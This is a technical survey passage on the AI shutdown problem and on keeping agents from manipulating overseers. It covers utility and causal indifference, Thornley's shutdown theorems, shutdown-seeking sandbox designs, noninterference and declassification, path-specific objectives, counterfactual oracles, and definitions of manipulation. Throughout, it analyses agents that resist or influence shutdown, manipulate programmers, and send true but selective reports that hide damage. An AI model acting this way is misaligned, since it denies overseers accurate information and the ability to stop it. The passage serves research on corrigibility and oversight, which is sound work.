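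The agent picks the action with the highest value of E[N | not pressed; a], so indifference is enough to protect the button if every action that changes the probability of a press has a lower value than some action that doesn't. Indifference doesn't protect against influences that leave this value unchanged or raise it slightly. A selective report could be one of these, since it may well take less work than a full one.

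Armstrong's theorem states that the agent makes the same decisions before the event whatever the event's probability is, so the probability of a press doesn't influence the agent. Protecting the button requires preventing influence in the opposite direction, from the agent to that probability. Armstrong recommended using an event such as a quantum measurement, partly because its probability stays constant. A press by an operator who reads the agent's reports is not such an event, because the reports can change its probability.

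Even the independence that the formula is meant to provide is incomplete, as Soares and colleagues show with a coin toss. Normal utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so an agent that only watches expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so E[N | not pressed; a] is 10. The agent will therefore build the arm as long as doing so lowers its expected utility by less than 5. By the same reasoning, an agent that expected people to shut it down after good news would have an incentive to change those people.

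The gap remains if the designer fixes the weights on the two utilities. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an agent that gives normal utility a weight of 0.75 and shutdown utility a weight of 0.25, whatever the real probability of a press. This agent can buy a lottery ticket and commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses. It then acts as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning. (Utility indifference also gives an agent no reason to pay for keeping the off-switch working in programs it builds.)

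### Setting the button instead of observing it

*Causal indifference* removes the incentive to build the arm by replacing the observed state of the button with an intervention. As Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, formulates it, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

q E[N | do(not pressed); a] + (1 − q) E[S | do(pressed); a],

where q is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Someone who sets the button from outside learns nothing about the coin, so the agent expects 5 with or without the arm.

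Taylor describes a mechanism that would simulate these interventions. A hidden three-sided die very rarely holds the button up, just as rarely pushes it down, and otherwise does nothing. The agent's utility counts only the runs in which the die acts. Physical force on the button makes no difference in those runs, so the agent has no reason to push or block it.

The agent also has a reason to prepare for a shutdown, because the shutdown term keeps its weight. It still runs the cleanup job, because with q = 1/2 the job scores 5.005, while leaving the button alone scores 5 and disabling it scores 4.5. The job's score is the same whether the job raises or lowers the real probability of a press.

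Taylor identifies two further problems, both caused by the agent ignoring almost everything that will really happen.

One problem with indifference is that the agent accepts bad bets. Suppose a bet costs 0.1 and pays 1 if someone pushes the shutdown button but the button stays up. If the button works, the bet almost never pays. But when the agent imagines that something outside is holding the button up, the programmers still push it 40% of the time, so the bet appears to gain 0.3 on average.

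The other problem is worse for oversight. Suppose the programmers will cut the power if they find that the button has failed. In the runs where the agent imagines the button held up, they try to press it 40% of the time and then cut the power, so continuing is worth only 6. The agent can persuade them not to want a shutdown, which raises this value to 9 after a penalty of 1. It therefore manipulates the programmers, and the real probability of a press falls from 0.4 to 0. The plain agent disabled the button because it made the same comparison between 6 and 9.

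Carey and Everitt give an example in which both kinds of indifference fail. A person wants the agent shut down half the time and, unless manipulated, asks for shutdown exactly when they want it. An agent with either kind of indifference manipulates the person because doing so slightly raises its score, and then obeys whatever the person says. The person's average utility is −1/4, which is worse than a shutdown.

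### Three theorems about shutdown

Each of these constructions modifies a particular utility function. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) instead asks which general features of an agent's preferences lead it to interfere with the button.

The first theorem concerns an agent with three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These options change the probability of a press and nothing else. A *lottery* here is a set of possible runs together with the probabilities the agent gives them. The theorem has six premises:

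- **Option Set Independence.** The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
- **Backward Induction.** The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action gives.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** The agent is indifferent between runs that differ only in which of the three options it chose.
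- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** The agent doesn't care about moving probability between lotteries it is indifferent between.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Better Chances.** The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X rather than Y to a lower one.

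The premises imply that an agent reliably tries to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers it unpressed, and to cause a press if it prefers it pressed. Backward Induction makes each option a mixture of a pressed outcome and an unpressed one. The two indifference premises and Transitivity make the pressed outcomes equally good across options, and likewise the unpressed ones, so the options differ only in how likely a press is. Better Chances then implies that the agent chooses the option most likely to lead to the outcome it prefers.

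This result does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The second theorem limits how often an agent can lack such a preference. Its premises are Option Set Independence, Transitivity and *Completeness*, which states that for any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other. If an agent that satisfies these premises has no preference between X and Y but prefers Z to X, it also prefers Z to Y.

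Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, with 0 to 5 discoveries in either case, and between two runs of the same length it prefers the one with more discoveries. Suppose it has no preference between a short run with 3 discoveries and a long run with 3. It must then prefer a long run with 4 to the short run with 3. So for each short run, there is at most one long run that the agent neither prefers to it nor disprefers. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run, the agent therefore has a preference in at least 30.

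The first theorem assumes that interference takes no time or resources, but a real agent would have to spend some. The third theorem shows that the agent will sometimes interfere even then. It keeps the premises of the second theorem and adds *Pareto Indifference*, which states that the agent is indifferent between runs with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown. The third theorem applies wherever the agent is patient, meaning that it will give up some utility now for enough utility later.

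Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, and is indifferent to an extra step with no discoveries. Then it prefers a run with 101 discoveries at step 2 to one with 50 discoveries at step 1 and a shutdown at step 2. It would give up 50 facts to prevent that shutdown, and a more patient agent would give up more.

An agent that reliably leaves the button alone therefore has to violate at least one premise. Utility indifference violates Option Set Independence, because the compensation varies to keep the agent indifferent. Training the agent to dislike tampering with the button instead violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley doubts that anyone could verify that this training had worked. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering it encountered in training, and still build a decoy button or talk its operators out of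 pressing the real one. Its dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's own proposal is to violate Completeness. Under *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST, the agent can prefer one run to another if they have the same length, but it has no preference between any two runs of different lengths. (A trajectory is one complete run, and shutdown makes it shorter.)

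This lack of preference has to be a *preferential gap* rather than indifference. If an agent is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one of them makes the agent prefer it, whereas a preferential gap can persist after an improvement. For example, a fact-discovering agent that satisfies POST prefers 4 discoveries to 3 in a long run, but it has no preference between the short run and the long run in any of the 36 pairs.

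POST compares complete runs, but an agent usually chooses between actions with uncertain results, so it also needs a rule for choosing between lotteries. In *Towards shutdownable agents: generalizing stochastic choice*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) call this rule *Neutrality*. An agent that follows it never makes sacrifices to shift probability between runs of different lengths. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that POST and some further conditions imply *Neutrality+*, under which an agent maximizes expected utility but ignores how likely each length is.

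In the numerical example, pressing the button makes the run short. Disabling the button lowers value by 1 and only makes long runs more likely, so a neutral agent refuses. The cleanup job that sets off the alarm makes long runs better by 0.01 and leaves short runs as they were. An agent that ignores the probability of each length therefore does the job, even though this makes a press much more likely. Neutrality stops an agent from giving up value to influence the button, but allows influence that is a side effect of something else.

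Neutral agents may deliberately influence the length of a run. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reward function for training such agents, which encourages them to choose randomly between the available lengths. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses an example in which an agent collects coins in a small grid and can delay the end of the game from step 2 to step 5 by moving onto a button. If the agent never touches the button, the game ends at step 2 with probability 1. An agent that is perfectly neutral by the measure used in training moves onto the button half the time, which lowers that probability to 1/2.

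Thorstad's own objection is that the neutral agent performs worse. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 99, the neutral agent collects 50 on average, while an ordinary agent can collect 99 every time. The loss grows without limit as the long game's payoff increases. Designers might accept this loss if shutdown resistance is otherwise likely and dangerous, so it matters how strong Thornley's theorems are.

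### Whether a request changes the agent's preference

Thorstad argues that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog may generally prefer to eat what it finds on a walk, but prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. An artificial agent could have the same kind of conditional preference.

A shutdown request can change an agent's preference in two ways. First, it is evidence that continuing may be dangerous. If continuing without a disaster is worth 10 and shutdown 0, but a request convinces the agent that continuing has a 5% chance of a disaster worth −1,000, the expected value of continuing is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so the agent prefers to shut down. Second, the request becomes part of the run, and an agent that cares about people's wishes isn't indifferent between honoring a request and evading it. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted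 Button Manipulation.

Thorstad's conclusion is limited to shutdowns that would prevent an existential catastrophe. In those cases, the theorem gives reason for alarm only if we also assume that agents will ignore or disbelieve emphatic warnings. Thornley argues that nobody knows how to build an agent that always does what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent that doesn't always do what people want can still respond to such a warning.

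This reply is reasonable for an agent that has received a request, but weaker for one that acts earlier. In Thorstad's model, people make the request before the agent decides whether to tamper with the button. An agent that sends a selective report acts before anyone has asked it to stop, and the report can ensure that nobody ever does. The request therefore cannot prevent the selective report, though caring about people's wishes might prevent this too.

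Thorstad also changes the requirement. Soares and colleagues and Thornley want agents that neither prevent nor cause a shutdown. Thorstad drops the ban on causing one, because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. If we compare the agent with a baseline, such as leaving the button alone, the requirement becomes

P(stop | agent's policy) ≥ P(stop | baseline).

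This change permits the job that sets off the alarm and forbids the one that covers the button, while noninterference forbids both. The change also helps with ordinary oversight. An agent that reports a fault in its own work makes shutdown more likely, so a ban on causing shutdown could discourage the report.

The older ban had a purpose, however. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent with a strong reason to want the shutdown button pressed, but no way to press it, might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it. Even a harmless agent could be useless if it got itself shut down whenever a task looked unpromising. Thorstad's requirement that agents pursue goals competently would count against the second agent, but a separate rule is needed to prohibit harm meant to provoke a shutdown.

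### Obedience and an informed human

The three conditions of Carey and Everitt's shutdown instructability are *obedience* (the agent shuts down when asked), *vigilance* (the person asks whenever, given what they know, a shutdown would be better for them) and *caution* (a shutdown would leave them no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline). Shutdown instructability does not require the agent's actions and the person's decision to be independent.

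Without caution, an agent could meet the other two conditions while making itself so indispensable that a vigilant person would never want to shut it down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three conditions leaves the person no worse off than the baseline on average. They also prove that obedience and vigilance together ensure that the agent does at least as well for the person as a shutdown would. This still holds if the person's values change, provided the change doesn't make the person less vigilant.

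Noninterference and vigilance can each hold without the other. An operator who stops 30% of runs at random, whatever the agent does, satisfies noninterference but isn't vigilant, because some of the runs that need stopping will continue. An agent that explains its mistakes clearly can make an operator vigilant, but it does so by changing which runs the operator stops, which violates noninterference.

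However, vigilance depends on what the person knows, and the agent can affect that. Suppose 80% of tasks are worth 10 to the person and 20% are worth −10, while a shutdown is worth 0. With full reports, a vigilant person stops the harmful 20%, and the average value is 8. If the agent sends the same uninformative report every time, the expected value of continuing is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. This is better than a shutdown, so a person who never stops the agent still counts as vigilant. The agent can therefore satisfy all three conditions while every harmful task runs to the end. A designer who wants the person to be well informed has to require that separately.

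The definition also permits manipulation about matters other than shutdown. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. Vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the person's true utility, so a designer would have to know that utility to check them exactly. A designer who knew it could tell the agent to maximize it instead. Carey and Everitt therefore present the conditions as a target for methods that require less knowledge of it, such as having AI advisors debate a plan in front of the person.

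### Agents whose goal is to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson considered an AI that seeks its own shutdown, the reverse of the usual problem. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops this into a failsafe. The agent's primary goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal is to do useful work if it can't achieve the first. Alternatively, its operators can promise to shut it down in exchange for good work, which Goldstein and Robinson also discuss.

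Conitzer's design puts one sandbox, or restricted computing environment, inside another. The agent works in the inner sandbox, and a shutdown button is just outside it, within the much stronger outer sandbox. The designers make the inner sandbox weak enough that an agent with any worrying ability can get out. For example, they might set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox when anyone visits it, so an agent that gained unrestricted internet access could immediately shut itself down. Puzzles about what other people are thinking could likewise let out an agent able to manipulate its operators.

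The agent itself tries to set off the alarm, so nobody has to recognize the danger in time or resist the temptation to keep a useful system running. But the plan works only if the designers anticipate every dangerous ability and ensure that each one gives the agent an easier way to reach the button than any harmful route.

The goal is also hard to state. An agent told to press the button might find a way to press it without shutting down. An agent told to get itself shut down might do so by blowing up the world. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to shut down by pressing the button. Even then, the agent might first create other powerful systems to make sure it stays off.

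People could undermine the design too. If the agent shuts itself down before doing any work, its operators may strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, until the sandbox no longer opens for a dangerous agent. Or they may come to depend on an agent that stays in the sandbox for years and then finds a way out.

If an agent wants to be shut down, and its operators will shut it down once they judge its work good enough, the agent has a stake in their judgment. It can get shut down despite poor work by giving them a misleading report.

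### Applying the two definitions

If any available action covers the button, the system fails both possibilistic and probabilistic noninterference, whatever the agent prefers. These proposals can pass only if we compare the agent's chosen action with a baseline of leaving the button alone.

| Agent | Disables the button for a cost of 1? | Runs the job that covers the button? | Runs the job that sets off the alarm? |
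|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Utility-indifferent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Causally indifferent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neutral about length | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown-instructable | No | No | Allowed |
| Shutdown-seeking | No | No | Yes |

The row for the shutdown-instructable agent assumes that the programmers, given what they know, need to make every press in the baseline. The alarm is allowed because vigilant people may ask for a shutdown more often than necessary. For the neutral agent, the job that covers the button should leave a tiny chance of a press, because otherwise the value of a short run is undefined.

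When actions are compared with the baseline, the possibilistic definition rejects disabling the button and covering it completely, but accepts the alarm. The probabilistic definition rejects every action in the table. By this measure, the three indifferent agents do better than the plain agent only when influence carries a penalty, and they do worse with the alarm.

A designer could add the missing condition by having the agent choose the best action among those that keep the probability of a press within some tolerance of the baseline. With a tolerance of 0.05, an indifferent agent would decline both cleanup jobs. A plain agent under the same rule would still gain from every shutdown it avoided, so it would have a reason to look for influences on the press that its probability estimate missed. Soares and colleagues similarly object that penalizing manipulation encourages the agent to search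 for methods outside the penalty's definition. Indifference would weaken that reason, so the two conditions could work together.

The rule's effect depends on the baseline. If the baseline is to send no report, an honest report that makes a stop more likely can violate the rule. If the baseline is a full report, the rule forbids replacing it with a selective one that makes a stop less likely. However, someone then has to define what counts as a full report.

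## Not manipulating overseers

The main objection to full independence is that an overseer's decision should depend on what the agent did and what it truthfully reports. An agent that kept its probability of being stopped constant would have to hide its own failures.

### An agent that never changes the odds

Suppose the agent damages something in 25% of its runs. With full reports, the operator stops 90% of the damaged runs and 10% of the clean ones, or 30% of all runs. With selective reports, the operator stops 2% of the damaged runs and 2% of the clean ones, because the reports never mention damage.

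If the agent must keep the probability of a stop at 0.30 whatever happens, it can't fully report damage, which would raise the probability to 0.90, or a clean run, which would lower it to 0.10. It can meet the requirement by sending the same message every time, but the operator then stops 30% of runs at random.

| Reports | Damaged runs that continue | Clean runs that the operator stops |
|---|---|---|
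| Full | 2.5% of all runs | 7.5% of all runs |
| Same message every time | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| Selective | 24.5% | 1.5% |

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, make a similar objection to proposals that count all intentional influence as manipulation. A system that chooses the order of math exercises would be useless if it didn't change what students believe.

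A weaker requirement would be that, for a given set of facts, the choice of report doesn't change the probability that the operator stops the run. The stop probabilities of 0.90 and 0.02 for a damaged run would then have to be equal, and so would those of 0.10 and 0.02 for a clean run. But an operator who receives a selective report can't tell a damaged run from a clean one, so the probability after that report is the same in both cases. All the probabilities therefore have to be equal, which means the operator is again stopping runs at random, whether or not they are damaged.

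This argument applies to any operator who learns about the run only from the agent, if the agent can send the same selective report in either case. To avoid it, a designer has to give the operator another source of facts or restrict the reports the agent can send or has reason to send.

### Influence only through an intermediary

Designers of encryption equipment faced a similar problem. Rushby describes a controller with a plaintext side, Red, and a network side, Black. Message bodies go from Red to Black through an encryption device, while headers go through a bypass because network switches have to read them. Red must influence Black, since all the data comes from Red, but only through the device or the bypass. Such a policy is *intransitive* because Red may not influence Black directly, even though Red may influence the device and the device may influence Black.

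For oversight, the intermediary could be a recorder, a program that logs the agent's actions and publishes the log to the operator. Even an honest recorder violates the original definition, whose purge deletes every action by the agent, including those in the published log. Haigh and Young gave what Rushby considers the first satisfactory alternative, in which the purge keeps an action if a permitted chain of later actions could have carried its effect to the sink.

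Van der Meyden gives an equivalent rule that is easy to apply by hand. To purge a sequence for the operator:

1. Start with a set that contains only the operator, and read the sequence from the last action back to the first.
2. If the party that took an action may influence anyone in the set, keep the action and add that party to the set.
3. Otherwise, delete the action.

Every party may influence itself. *Intransitive noninterference* requires the operator to see the same thing after the full sequence as after the purged one.

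In the sequence "overwrite, publish, reassure", the agent overwrites a file, the recorder publishes its log, and the agent then tries to put a reassuring message directly on the operator's screen.

| Action, last to first | Party | Set before this step | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reassure" | Agent | Operator | No |
| "Publish" | Recorder | Operator | Yes |
| "Overwrite" | Agent | Operator, recorder | Yes |

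The purged sequence is "overwrite, publish". The new definition therefore allows the operator to learn from the log that the agent overwrote a file, but the machine violates it if the reassuring message appears. The original purge would leave only "publish", so it would also forbid the log entry. The delaying machine, where a postponement makes the next press of the stop button fail, still violates the new definition because no recorder acts after the agent in "postpone, stop", so the rule deletes "postpone".

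Unwinding proofs need one change, to the step consistency condition. The condition originally applied to any two states that look alike to the operator, but Rushby's version applies only if the states also look alike to the party that is acting. So when the recorder publishes, the operator may learn about any difference that the recorder could already see.

The definition also permits some influence that no intermediary could carry. Suppose two agents each have their own recorder. Once both recorders have published, the purge keeps both agents' earlier actions in their original order. The definition therefore allows a machine to show the operator which agent acted first, although neither recorder has that information. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) cites this kind of hidden channel as a reason to prefer van der Meyden's stricter *TA-security*. TA-security tracks the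 most each party is allowed to know, and an action can pass on only what the acting party is allowed to know.

Nondeterminism creates another gap. *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems* (Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2012) describes a machine where the sink can't deduce whether the source acted, yet in one state the source's action determines whether the sink later sees 0 or 1. The sink learns nothing because either result could also have come about another way. A definition can rule out such effects by requiring the condition to hold from every reachable state, not just the initial one. Oversight needs this stronger requirement because an agent can steer a decision without revealing anything about itself.

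### What the intermediary lets through

Rushby remarks that specifying what the intermediaries must do is a separate problem. If the recorder publishes whatever text the agent gives it, the agent can report selectively without violating intransitive noninterference.

*Using Architecture to Reason About Information Security* (Chong and van der Meyden, 2014) limits what a permitted channel can carry by attaching a *filter function* to it. The function takes the actions so far and computes the only information that may pass. For example, a recorder's filter might pass only the number of damaged files, calculated from the log. Two runs with the same number of damaged files must then look the same to the operator, whatever the agent wrote. This stops the agent from using selective wording, but it also stops the agent from explaining how the damage happened.

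Programmers write similar exceptions into software. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) defines *declassification*, which lowers the secrecy of information, and *endorsement*. Accepting an agent's report as a basis for the stop decision is an endorsement because it lets less trusted material influence a protected decision.

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, classify exceptions by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. They warn that restricting one of these can leave another unrestricted. Suppose a shop may log at most four digits of a card number for each purchase. If an attacker can choose which digits are logged, a few purchases reveal the whole number. An agent that reports selectively exploits the same gap. A rule that only true statements may influence the operator restricts what gets through, but it lets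 the agent choose which true statements to make.

In a policy called *delimited release*, the programmer specifies exactly what the program may reveal by naming an expression e. Any two starting states with the same public data and the same value of e must then produce the same public results. For oversight, e could be the number of damaged files and the public result could be the operator's decision.

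As with nondeducibility on strategies, the result depends on what the modeler allows to vary. If the agent can switch reports while e stays the same, the example fails, because the switch changes the probability of a stop on a damaged run from 0.90 to 0.02. If the agent's behavior is fixed, an agent that always reports selectively passes, because the operator's decision does not depend on the damage.

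Two further rules limit how an attacker can exploit an exception. *Robust declassification* requires that an attacker who interferes with the system learn no more than one who only watches. In Kanniwadi and Myers's example, a program publishes u × s, where s is secret and the attacker can change u from its usual value of 0. By setting u to 1, the attacker sees s instead of 0. *Transparent endorsement* requires that a system endorse a value only if its supplier could already read the information in it. This rule blocks Bob's bid of "Alice's bid plus one". It would also reject a report that the agent fitted to a secret inspection plan.

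Kanniwadi and Myers express such rules by comparing a real attacker with a weaker, "ideal" one. A system is secure if, for every real attacker, some ideal attacker would produce equivalent behavior. The guarantee depends on which powers the ideal attacker lacks. To rule out selective reports, a designer could let the ideal agent send only full reports. The report-and-stop system would then fail, because no ideal agent can reduce the probability of a stop after damage to 0.02. The system would pass if the operator also read the recorder's log and based the decision on it, regardless of what the agent omitted.

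### Removing the reason to influence

Alternatively, designers can leave the channel open but train the agent so that it gains nothing by exploiting it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for what it calls *delicate* parts of the world, for which it is hard to write a reward and which an agent could easily harm by influencing them on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

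The proposal uses Pearl's *path-specific effect*, which measures how much of an action's effect travels along chosen arrows of a causal graph:

1. Choose a baseline action b, such as sending a full report.
2. Choose the arrows along which the effect should count.
3. Replace b with another action a, but let only the chosen arrows carry the change. Every other arrow carries the value it would have had under b.
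4. Compare the outcome with the outcome under b.

Write Z for the delicate variable and Z_b for the value it would take under the baseline. If the chosen arrows leave out every route from the action to Z, then maximizing the path-specific effect on utility is the same as maximizing

E[U(a, Z_b)].

The agent's action can't change Z_b, so the graph used for scoring has no path from the decision through Z to the utility. The agent therefore has no control incentive on Z.

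The agent that scores 10 for an uninterrupted run and 0 for a stopped one averaged 7 with full reports and 9.8 with selective reports. If Z is the operator's decision and the baseline is a full report, the agent averages 7 with either kind of report, because its score uses the decision the operator would have made after a full report.

A designer may want to cut only some of the routes. Suppose careful work subtracts 1 from the agent's score and lowers the rate of damage from 25% to 5%. With full reports, the probability of a stop falls from 0.30 to 0.14. If the objective keeps the route from the damage to the decision and cuts only the route from the choice of report, careful work scores 8.6 − 1 = 7.6 and careless work scores 7. The agent then has a reason to avoid damage but no reason to conceal it. If the objective cut both routes, careful work would only lower the agent's score.

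Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated the method in a small game in which an agent fetches an ice cream. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent scored as if the person never moved takes the long way. When the researchers made 10% of the second agent's actions random, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, responding to a change it had not planned.

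However, as with the indifferent agents and their cleanup jobs, an agent can still cause an effect after its reason for causing it is removed. If a selective report saves the agent a little effort, the agent still sends it, and the actual probability of a stop falls from 0.30 to 0.02.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add the condition that the delicate variable be *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in exactly the right places but not when someone fumbles with it. An operator who relies entirely on the agent's reports is not stable, because an omission can mislead the operator even if the agent didn't intend it to.

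Their second experiment shows the effect of instability. In a simulated recommendation system, users became more interested in the topics they saw. The new objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

The method also needs a causal graph, a baseline and an estimate of what would have happened under that baseline. Experiments can identify the required path-specific effects only within a single time step, so for other effects designers have to use simulations or make further assumptions. They also have to decide which variables are delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision.

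The security and causal approaches differ in what they guarantee and what they require people to trust.

| | Recorder with a filter | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The effect of any agent on the operator | One agent's gain from influencing the operator |
| Selective report sent to avoid a stop | Blocked | Earns no advantage |
| Selective report sent to save effort | Blocked | Allowed |
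| Agent's own explanations | Lost unless the filter admits them | Kept |
| After retraining for a different goal | Still holds | May no longer hold |
| What people must trust | The log, the filter and the absence of other channels | The causal model, the baseline and the training |

A designer could use both, with a filtered log for the facts and a path-specific objective for any explanation the agent adds. The operator could then check the explanation against the log, and the agent would gain nothing by making it misleading.

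### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A *counterfactual oracle* blocks a route of influence in the world, rather than in the designer's model as the path-specific objective does. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worry that a capable oracle could choose answers that persuade its users to release it.

In this design, a random "erasure" occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores the answer against what happens. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

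Write F for the quantity in question, o for the oracle's answer and E for an erasure. If the score after an erasure is −(F − o)², its expected value is

−Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)².

Nobody reads the answer, so the first term doesn't depend on it. The second term is largest when o = E[F | E], so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if its answer stays hidden.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, a published prediction of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. An oracle scored on published predictions could instead have answered 10.5, which would have come true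 because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

For oversight, an operator might ask the oracle how many damaged files a full inspection would find. In one run out of 100, the system would hide the answer from the operator and an automatic inspection would score it. The oracle's score is then independent of the operator's reaction by construction. This removes any reward for influencing the operator's decision, but the decision still depends on the answer, so the system does not satisfy noninterference.

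The design removes the reason to manipulate only if the answer can't influence the automatic judge. The judge also needs an outcome to measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. People also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer.

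Even an accurate answer describes what would happen if nobody read it. This can be an advantage, because people who ask about a future risk usually want to prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) calls such a prediction a "self-negating" prophecy and proposes a version of the oracle in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning. Neither version protects readers from misleading material that the score doesn't measure. If the judge checks only the number of damaged files, the explanation around that number can be as selective as before.

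### A true report that misleads

So far, "manipulation" has had no definition of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments to lead people to beliefs they authentically endorse. Researchers disagree, the report notes, about where one ends and the other begins.

A true but selective report is a useful test for a definition of manipulation. Suppose an agent overwrites a customer's file, then sends a report that truthfully lists nine tasks it completed correctly but doesn't mention the file. In a similar case from Carroll and colleagues, someone tries to keep a traveler off a plane by talking about real recent crashes. A ban on false statements would permit both. Carroll and colleagues consider incentive, intent, covertness and harm as possible parts of a definition. An incentive alone doesn't show that an agent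 manipulated anyone, because the agent may not act on it.

Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. Suppose an agent leaves a file out of its report. The report counts as manipulation if the agent omitted the file to avoid being stopped, but not if training had merely taught it to be brief. Requiring intent can therefore make the definition too narrow, while dropping the requirement can make it too broad, because an accident caused by one random action could count as manipulation. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure intent.

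*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing the designers' or users' intent to the system, or asking whether they could have foreseen the harm, as in negligence law. The second test would cover the brief report if the system's developers could have predicted the omission. Developers would find it hard to argue that they couldn't, given how often Smyth and colleagues found misleading reports.

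Carroll and colleagues define **covertness** as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences. The report is covert if the operator thinks it is complete. If the agent adds the heading "successes only", the report is no longer covert, but a busy operator may still let the run continue. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that some manipulation, such as a guilt trip, is done openly.

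*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts manipulation with influence through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. The selective report fits both descriptions of persuasion, because the operator can examine all nine statements and find nothing wrong with them. The second paper also defines manipulation as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy, which would cover a deliberate omission but again depends on intent.

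Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition of harm under which an action is harmful if the person would have been better off without it. Suppose a clean run is worth 10 to the operator, a damaged run −10 and a stopped run 0.

| Reports | Average value of a clean run | Average value of a damaged run | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9 | −1 | 6.5 |
| Selective | 9.8 | −9.8 | 4.9 |

Selective reports leave the operator 1.6 worse off on average than full reports. On clean runs, however, they help by preventing mistaken stops, so testing one run at a time would show no harm there. The measured effect also depends on what selective reports are compared with. If the operator would stop every run that came without a report, the average without reports would be 0, and selective reports would appear to leave the operator 4.9 better off.

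### Evidence and manipulation can have the same effect

Suppose an alarm has gone off and the operator will stop the run with probability 0.30. One agent lowers this to 0.10 by attaching a genuine test result showing that the alarm was false. Another lowers it to 0.10 by leaving a failed test out of its report. An independence condition based only on how the agent's choice changes the probability of a stop treats both cases alike, so it cannot separate persuasion by evidence from manipulation.

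A condition that can separate them has to include the facts. One possibility is to compare the operator's decision with the decision the same operator would make after seeing the full record. For every possible state of the facts f, it would require

|P(stop | f, agent's report) − P(stop | f, full record)| ≤ ε.

The probability of a stop can still differ between a damaged run and a clean one, so honest reports remain useful. Suppose the full record leads to a stop with probability 0.90 after damage and 0.10 otherwise, and ε is 0.05.

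| Agent's report | Stop after damage | Stop after a clean run | Largest gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, accurate summary | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.03 | Passes |
| Selective report | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.88 | Fails |
| Same message every time | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Fails |

The last row shows why the condition must apply to each state of the facts separately. When damage occurs in 25% of runs, the overall probability of a stop is 0.30 with either the full record or the constant message.

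This requirement also fills a gap in Carey and Everitt's idea of vigilance, which accepts whatever the person knows. But someone has to decide what the full record contains, and it may be too long to read. An operator faced with 10,000 lines might miss damage that a good summary would have made obvious, and the summary would then fail the test because it would lead to a different decision than the full record. A designer could instead use the decision of a careful reader with plenty of time as the standard, but would then have to estimate what that reader would decide.

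The condition also covers only the operator's decision, not how the agent influenced it. An agent that used a guilt trip to make a tired operator stop a damaged run would satisfy the condition, because a careful reader would have made the same decision. To forbid the guilt trip, a designer would need a separate rule about how the agent may influence people.

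## What happens when systems are joined

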